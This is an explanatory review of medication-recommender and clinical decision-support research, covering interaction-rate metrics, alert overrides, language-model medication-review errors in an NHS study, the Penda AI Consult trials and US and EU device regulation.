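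In other cases, the doctor has already removed most of the risk. Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, raises the concentration of simvastatin, so doctors limit simvastatin to 20 mg a day. Calcium blocks the absorption of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, so patients take them some hours apart. Bauer and colleagues found that the Erlangen software still raised alerts for patients whose doctors had taken these precautions. A recommender's interaction graph can't represent these precautions either, because it contains no doses or times.

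Doctors don't always handle interactions well. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* attributes an estimated 5% to 14% of adverse events among hospital patients to interactions, and notes that prescribers and pharmacists often don't know how to manage a pair they can't avoid. It counts a failure to manage an interaction as a medical error. On that view, candesartan with spironolactone is good treatment if someone checks the patient's potassium and an error otherwise. The drug list is the same either way, so a model trained only on drug lists can't learn which interacting pairs to avoid.

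### DNMDR's substitution

A paper can easily count avoiding a flagged pair as a success, as the case study in *DNMDR* does. The model had to predict the drugs for the third hospital stay of a patient whose cancer had spread to the bones and lungs. The doctors had prescribed potassium (A12B) with a drug from C02D, a group that includes hydralazine and lowers blood pressure by relaxing small arteries. The interaction graph links the two codes. *DNMDR* instead recommended potassium with a beta blocker (C07A), and the paper concludes that this reduces interactions while still treating high blood pressure.

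The evidence against the original pair is weak. The paper lists breathing difficulties, stomach ulcers, nerve damage, eczema and heart failure as possible side effects. But doctors give some patients hydralazine for heart failure, and give potassium to replace what diuretics remove. Reports that list both drugs will therefore often mention heart failure and breathlessness, even if the combination caused neither.

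The substitute also brings a better-established problem. *DNMDR* gave a score of 0.98 to R03A, a group of inhaled drugs that open the airways by stimulating beta-2 receptors. Beta blockers (C07A) can block those receptors, so the two drugs may work against each other, and some beta blockers can dangerously narrow the airways in people with asthma. The risk is smaller with beta blockers that act mainly on the heart, but a level 3 code doesn't specify which kind the patient would get. The doctors had prescribed neither group during this stay. The paper defends R03A as a reasonable treatment for breathlessness but doesn't mention the conflict with C07A.

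The substitution looks less important beside the rest of the list. Ten of the model's 18 codes were among the doctors' 15, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. The five it missed included drugs for anxiety (N05B), although anxiety was one of the diagnoses for that stay, and thyroid hormones (H03A), which the doctors had prescribed at all three stays. The diagnosis of an underactive thyroid appears only in the codes for the first stay, so the model may not have retained it. Nothing in the paper suggests that the interaction penalty caused this omission. Still, going without thyroid hormone would probably harm this patient more than taking the pair of drugs that the model avoided.

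The paper treats the model's agreement with doctors as evidence of accuracy and its disagreement as evidence of sound or safer judgement, so almost any output would look good. It also confuses C02D with beta blockers and misreads the code for inserting a chest drain as a pacemaker procedure. Having a clinician review the lists without knowing which one came from the model would be a much better test.

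### When leaving a drug out is worse

Sometimes a risky drug has no good substitute. Bauer and colleagues found that few alerts about drugs that are risky for older people were relevant in practice, because doctors had no better alternative for the illness. The doctor must then either accept the risk or leave the illness untreated.

The Erlangen pharmacists' work suggests that missing treatment deserves at least as much attention as interactions. They made 86 recommendations because of an alert, 21 of them about interactions. They made another 158 without an alert, and the largest group of these, 80, concerned the choice of drugs, for example when a patient clearly needed a drug that nobody had prescribed. Most of the errors in both groups did no harm. An interaction penalty can only discourage a model from recommending drugs, so it can't correct omissions and may add to them.

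### How often doctors override alerts

Alert records are better evidence than prescriptions alone of whether a doctor knew about an interaction, because the software warns the doctor before the order goes through. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

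Doctors who override interaction alerts usually say they are managing the risk. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). These answers are weak evidence that the risk was managed, since choosing "will monitor" from a menu takes a second and doesn't prove that the doctor monitored the patient.

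Independent reviews are more useful, but their results vary widely. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in which alerts hospitals show and how strict the reviewers are.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 very severe alerts at a large teaching hospital from 2019 to 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists saw a reason to recommend a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Almost half of the alerts were for combining an oral anticoagulant with an injected one. According to the study, false alarms occurred partly because the software checked too wide a time window, so many of these patients may have been switching from one drug to the other. Benchmarks that merge a whole hospital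 stay into one medication list can also count interactions between drugs that the patient did not take at the same time.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is less reassuring. It examined 496 overrides in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Reviewers considered 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the typical prescriber may do better. Even so, the nearly one-third of overrides not considered appropriate support Yang and colleagues' suspicion that some interacting prescriptions are mistakes.

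### Evidence that some overrides lead to harm

Inappropriate overrides are also followed by more adverse events than appropriate ones. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes a study by Wong and colleagues that counted definite and potential adverse drug events after doctors overrode alerts. For interaction alerts, there were 11.4 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. Across five types of alert, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override, and patients spent around two days longer in intensive care.

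Some of that difference may have other causes. Sicker patients have longer stays, more alerts and more adverse events, and the count includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. Still, the difference is large enough to be strong evidence against the assumption behind the adjusted interaction rate, that every pair doctors prescribe is safe. It also shows that the risk following the same kind of alert can vary greatly, depending on whether the doctor had a good reason to continue.

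If flagged drug pairs were generally harmful, persuading doctors to avoid them should help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other study, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts changed what doctors prescribed (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27), but the reduction in the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent was small and uncertain (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34). The second interval includes both a substantial benefit and some harm, so the studies don't show that alerts are useless, only that a drop in flagged prescriptions can't be taken as a drop in injuries.

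Warning doctors about fewer interactions gave better results in one trial. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues studied nine Dutch intensive care units that switched at different times to software that warned only about high-risk combinations (*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*). Doctors gave 12% fewer of these combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary by AONL, a US association of nurse leaders. *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) reports that monitoring also improved when doctors couldn't avoid a combination, and that patients left intensive care sooner.

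A recommender could copy this approach by penalising only a short list of drug pairs that intensive-care specialists consider dangerous. It would probably lose less agreement with doctors than SafeDrug does at strict targets, because it would not penalise the many routine combinations. The disagreements that the penalty did cause would also be easier to justify.

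## Clinical harms that an interaction limit does not prevent

A recommender could avoid every dangerous pair of drugs and still harm patients, because an interaction limit depends only on which drugs are listed together. A particular patient can also be harmed by a single drug, by the way they take it, or by an untreated illness.

### Hazards that involve only one drug

Normand and colleagues tested a language model on the records of British patients. To find suitable patients, they searched the records of 200,000 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside for well-known prescribing hazards. The table shows how many patients met the criteria for each of eight hazards for at least 14 days since the start of 2020, which gives a rough idea of how much risk comes from something other than drug pairs.

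| Hazard | What it involves | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Beta blocker with asthma | drug and illness | 2,279 |
| Methotrexate without folic acid | missing protective drug | 493 |
| Methotrexate without liver tests | missing test | 454 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | two drugs | 337 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | drug and illness | 273 |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller with a peptic ulcer | drug and illness | 97 |
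| Combined hormonal contraceptive with severe obesity | drug and illness | 34 |
| Diltiazem or verapamil with heart failure | drug and illness | 17 |

Only one of the eight hazards is an interaction between two drugs, and it accounts for about 8% of the patients. Two-thirds of the patients were taking a drug that conflicts with an illness. These shares depend on which hazards the researchers picked from a list of 56, and another selection might include more interactions. The rules also give unnecessary warnings, much as interaction alerts do. An expert clinician reviewed 73 of the flagged patients and thought 51 needed a change.

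Recommenders can also check for conflicts between drugs and illnesses, as LEAP's training reward did in 2017 and SEMPA's final filter does. But the interaction rate doesn't count these conflicts, so avoiding a beta blocker in a patient with asthma doesn't improve it.

### When the same list can be safe or dangerous

Many of the 45 cases that Normand and colleagues describe depend on facts that a list of drug names can't contain. One pregnant woman had two prescriptions for the antidepressant venlafaxine, 225 mg once a day and 150 mg twice a day. The first had replaced the second, but together they would come to 525 mg a day, well above the usual maximum of 375 mg. A recommender would output "venlafaxine" for either prescription or for both.

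A list of drug codes can hide duplicate drugs. The record of a 95-year-old man showed both ramipril and quinapril, two ACE inhibitors that could cause very low blood pressure and kidney injury if he took them together. He was taking only ramipril while the pharmacy was out of quinapril. Both drugs have the level 3 code C09A, which can appear only once in a list, so the list would look the same if he were taking both.

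The risk of harm also depends on how a drug is taken. One patient, a smoker who had previously had a blood clot in the lungs, was using an oestrogen gel for menopausal symptoms. Oestrogen tablets raise the risk of clots, but according to the study, oestrogen absorbed through the skin does not. The ATC system gives both forms the same code.

An interaction limit can also create a hazard. A 54-year-old woman was taking sertraline and duloxetine, two antidepressants that together can cause serotonin syndrome. A program that enforces a limit might reasonably drop duloxetine from her list. But patients have to come off duloxetine gradually, and the list shows only whether a drug is included, so a doctor who followed it literally would stop the drug abruptly.

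Some harms build up across several drugs. Anticholinergic drugs block the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and in older people they can cause confusion, constipation and falls. Doctors estimate the total burden by scoring each drug and adding the scores. The language model missed a patient with a total score of 6. Six drugs with one point each would reach that total, though any two of them would score only 2. A table of drug pairs would therefore either miss the problem or forbid pairs that are harmless by themselves.

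Poor kidney function or an allergy can make a drug dangerous on its own. In RxEval, for example, a model chose enoxaparin for a patient with a heparin allergy. One of the British patients had type 2 diabetes and badly damaged kidneys and was taking metformin. The language model recommended stopping the metformin but suggested no replacement. The patient's blood sugar was already too high, so this advice would have removed the danger from metformin but risked raising blood sugar further.

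No interaction limit can prevent this kind of undertreatment, because an empty list satisfies every limit. High agreement with doctors doesn't rule it out either. *DrugDoctor* (Kuang and Xie, 2024) compares three recommenders on a MIMIC-III patient whose diagnoses included diabetes and liver cancer. At the first stay, the doctors prescribed 24 drug codes, including insulin. COGNet recommended 29 codes and SHAPE, a model from 2023, recommended 32, but neither list included a diabetes drug. COGNet's list still had a Jaccard similarity of 0.61 with the doctors' list, above its average of 0.53. DrugDoctor recommended insulin at both stays. The patient still had diabetes at the second stay, but the doctors' list had no diabetes drug, so the insulin counted as an error.

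### Patients with unusual diagnoses

A model learns least about illnesses that are rare in its training data. *Leave No Patient Behind* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RAREMed, a recommender meant to reduce the resulting gap. Before RAREMed learns to recommend drugs, it is trained on two other tasks using the same records. The first is to predict whether a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures belong to the same patient. The second is to reconstruct a patient's codes from the model's numerical summary of that patient, which should stop the summary from losing the rare codes.

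To test this, they divided MIMIC-IV patients into five equal groups by how common each patient's rarest diagnosis was. The table gives the Jaccard similarity for each group.

| Version | Most common | Second | Third | Fourth | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two extra tasks | 0.472 | 0.467 | 0.453 | 0.448 | 0.441 |
| Full RAREMed | 0.477 | 0.470 | 0.459 | 0.454 | 0.452 |

The extra tasks helped the group with the rarest diagnoses most, but they closed less than a fifth of the accuracy gap between that group and the one with the most common diagnoses. Even in a model designed for patients with rare diagnoses, accuracy is lower in each successively rarer group. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between the groups in older recommenders.

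"Rare" here means rare in one hospital's codes, so a common illness with an unusual code would count. Patients with rarer diagnoses also had more diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and their drugs were less common. This is partly because a patient with 30 diagnosis codes is more likely to have a rare one than a patient with five. The lower accuracy may therefore come from complicated illness in general. Either way, the patients who are hardest to treat get the least accurate lists, and an average interaction rate does not show this. RAREMed's rate was 0.051 on MIMIC-IV, far below the doctors' 0.081.

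New patients may also get worse recommendations, since the model has no history for them. In Kuang and Xie's tests, DrugDoctor's lead over COGNet and SHAPE was especially large for new patients. How much accuracy a model loses depends on its design. When Zhao and colleagues treated every MIMIC-IV stay as a new patient's first, COGNet's Jaccard similarity fell from 0.452 to 0.431, while SafeDrug's hardly changed, probably because only COGNet, of the two, uses earlier prescriptions.

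### Facts missing from the record

A standard recommender treats a missing diagnosis code as if the patient didn't have the illness, whereas a doctor would often ask. *Coupled Graph--Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (August 2026) introduces GeriMedBench, a benchmark for asking about missing information. It has 76 cases based on Korean and Japanese guidance for prescribing to older people. Each case hides facts that could change the decision, such as an illness, another drug or a risk that comes with age. The system may ask three questions before it decides which drugs to recommend, which to avoid, which need caution and what the alternatives are.

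The paper also presents its own system, ATLAS, which starts from a network of guideline statements about drugs, illnesses and risks. It treats anything the patient hasn't mentioned as unknown. It first asks about the unknown fact with the most serious possible consequences. If several are equally serious, it asks about the one that affects the most decisions. After each answer, it revises only the affected decisions.

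| System | Fully correct decisions | Unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 23.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.6% | 13.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0% | 0% |

MedGemma, a medical language model, made no unsafe recommendations but got no case completely right. A safety score that counts only dangerous recommendations would be the same for MedGemma and ATLAS.

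Systems did much better on 201 cases that included the whole patient profile. ATLAS got 92.0% of them fully right and Gemini got 38.3%. Missing information is probably one reason for the difference between the two sets of cases, but the 201 cases also follow European and American guidance, so the sets may differ in difficulty.

ATLAS's lead on GeriMedBench, 18 correct cases against six for Gemini, is also hard to interpret because ATLAS works directly from the guidelines that define the right answers. The paper acknowledges that its comparison doesn't separate this advantage from the rest of the design. ATLAS was hardly better than the other systems at revising decisions after new information, scoring 44.2% against 43.7% for Qwen3-30B, a much simpler setup.

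The figures for unsafe recommendations come from an automatic evaluator, which found none by ATLAS in either set of cases. Three clinicians then reviewed 40 cases from the two sets without knowing which system had produced which answer. They preferred ATLAS on all five criteria, but the majority judged one of its recommendations potentially unsafe, along with two of Gemini's, so the evaluator had evidently missed at least one unsafe recommendation.

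### The NHS study of medication reviews

Normand and colleagues' study, published in December 2025, is more informative about errors in practice because it used real patients' records and an expert clinician reviewed every case. It tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for public download in August 2025. The model read each patient's coded general-practice history, listed any problems with their current drugs, and proposed what to do about them. It had no access to free-text notes or reference works.

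The researchers chose 300 patients. A hundred had at least one of the prescribing hazards, another hundred had none but were similar to the first group in age, sex and number of drugs, and the last hundred came from the remaining patients without a hazard. The researchers then excluded 23 records with poor data, leaving 277 patients.

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. Of the 71 patients without such a problem, it correctly did not flag 59, a specificity of 83.1%.

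The model was much better at detecting that something was wrong than at working out what to do about it. Among the 206 patients who needed help, it identified every problem correctly in 121, and for 71 of those (34% of the 206) it also proposed a fully correct action. Adding the 59 patients it rightly left alone gives 130 of 277, or 46.9%.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance. The clinician worked alone and could see the model's answers while judging them, which makes agreement more likely. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before, but cleared only 62.9% of those it had previously cleared. From this they calculate that about 88% agreement on whether a patient had a problem would be expected, but the clinician agreed with the original run 96% of the time, more often than the repeat run did.

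#### What went wrong

The researchers counted 178 failures and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence when facts were uncertain | 51 |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 |
| Getting a medical fact wrong | 25 |

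The first four causes are errors of context, which outnumber factual errors by 153 to 25. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. These drugs would suit a fitter patient, but the clinician considered stopping them appropriate care near the end of life.

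In another case, a woman was taking ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one, though she needed both because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg. For another woman, who had type 1 diabetes and no insulin on her record, it recommended starting insulin urgently. She must already have been getting it, probably from a hospital clinic whose prescriptions don't appear in the general practice record.

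Some of the factual errors were bizarre. In three cases, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. It described the product as containing the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel in one case, as a calcium channel blocker in another, and as an opioid in the third. Software could prevent such mistakes by looking up each product in a drug dictionary.

The ratio of six to one depends on how one classifies the 30 failures about British healthcare. Normand and colleagues describe these as a gap in the model's basic knowledge, and counting them as factual failures would reduce the ratio to about two to one. Some of the other failures may reflect the set-up more than the model's reasoning, since the records left out patients' wishes and the instructions required a specific action instead of vague advice. The model also could not ask for more information.

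A clinician graded what would probably happen if someone followed the faulty advice without checking it. In 48.3% of failures the patient would not be harmed, in 43.5% the harm would be mild, and in 7.5% it would be moderate, meaning that the patient would need more treatment or suffer permanent damage. One failure was potentially severe, and the clinician judged none likely to cause death. In the potentially severe case, the model advised immediately stopping verapamil for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Verapamil is risky in heart failure, but it was controlling her heart rate, so her doctors needed to plan a replacement before stopping it.

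#### Which patients got the worst advice

The model did worse with complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term illnesses, but all three factors tend to rise together, so the study couldn't separate their effects. Changing the ethnicity stated in the record to White, Asian or Black made almost no difference.

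#### What carries over to recommenders

The percentages don't apply directly to medication recommendation, because the model reviewed drugs that patients were already taking instead of drawing up a new list. The drugs were mostly long-term ones from general practice, and Normand and colleagues point out that mistakes in such reviews may do less damage than mistakes in emergency prescribing. The model is also more than a year old, and stronger ones were available even then. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but RxEval's results suggest that some would remain.

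The kinds of error are more likely to apply to standard recommenders, because these have even less context. They don't receive the reason for a prescription, the goals of care or any information about whether the patient takes the drug. A recommender that outputs only drug names gives no advice about how to stop a drug, so the doctor has to work that out.

### Trials that follow patients

Testing whether a recommender makes patients safer requires trials that compare patients treated with and without it. Ahmad Zuber and colleagues found no evidence from such trials for the learned systems in their September 2026 review. Of the ten studies they included, only one tested a recommender on MIMIC-III, and it measured accuracy and interaction rates without following any patients. They rated four of the ten at high risk of bias, and all four were studies of learned systems. The review didn't search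 some important databases, including Cochrane's register of trials, so it could have missed a trial.

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of assistant, which comments on a clinician's own decisions. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice.

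*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool, or about one fewer for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The research team included Penda and OpenAI staff, so an independent test was desirable.

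A randomised trial followed in June 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

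As in the earlier study, the clinicians' documented work improved. Reviewers were more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate with AI Consult (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). But the trial found no clear improvement in prescribing. Clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 46% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

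One reason may be that clinicians often didn't follow good advice. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought their response was justified in 28.4% of cases. Doctors also override most interaction alerts, so they could fail to follow a recommender's lists even if the lists were excellent.

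The trial found no sign that AI Consult harmed anyone. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. There were too few events to rule out rare harms. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a statement from the trial team, estimates that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients. It adds that many primary care patients recover on their own, which leaves little room for better decisions to improve outcomes.

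A recommender could do more good or more harm to hospital patients on 20 drugs, but a trial would still have to be large. In the Australian study described earlier, interactions harmed 0.9% of patients. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 10,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of this rate, and nearly 80,000 to detect a reduction of a fifth. Randomising doctors instead of patients would raise these numbers. Counting all serious harm from drugs and from untreated illness would make the trial more practical, because such events are more common. It would also show whether the recommender had prevented interactions by withholding treatment that patients needed.

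### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in the US if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A recommender that outputs only a neural network's scores would probably fail the last condition, and the Food and Drug Administration could then regulate it as a device.

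The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A recommender for intensive care would probably be in class IIb or III. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is in a device that needs an outside assessment, and sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.
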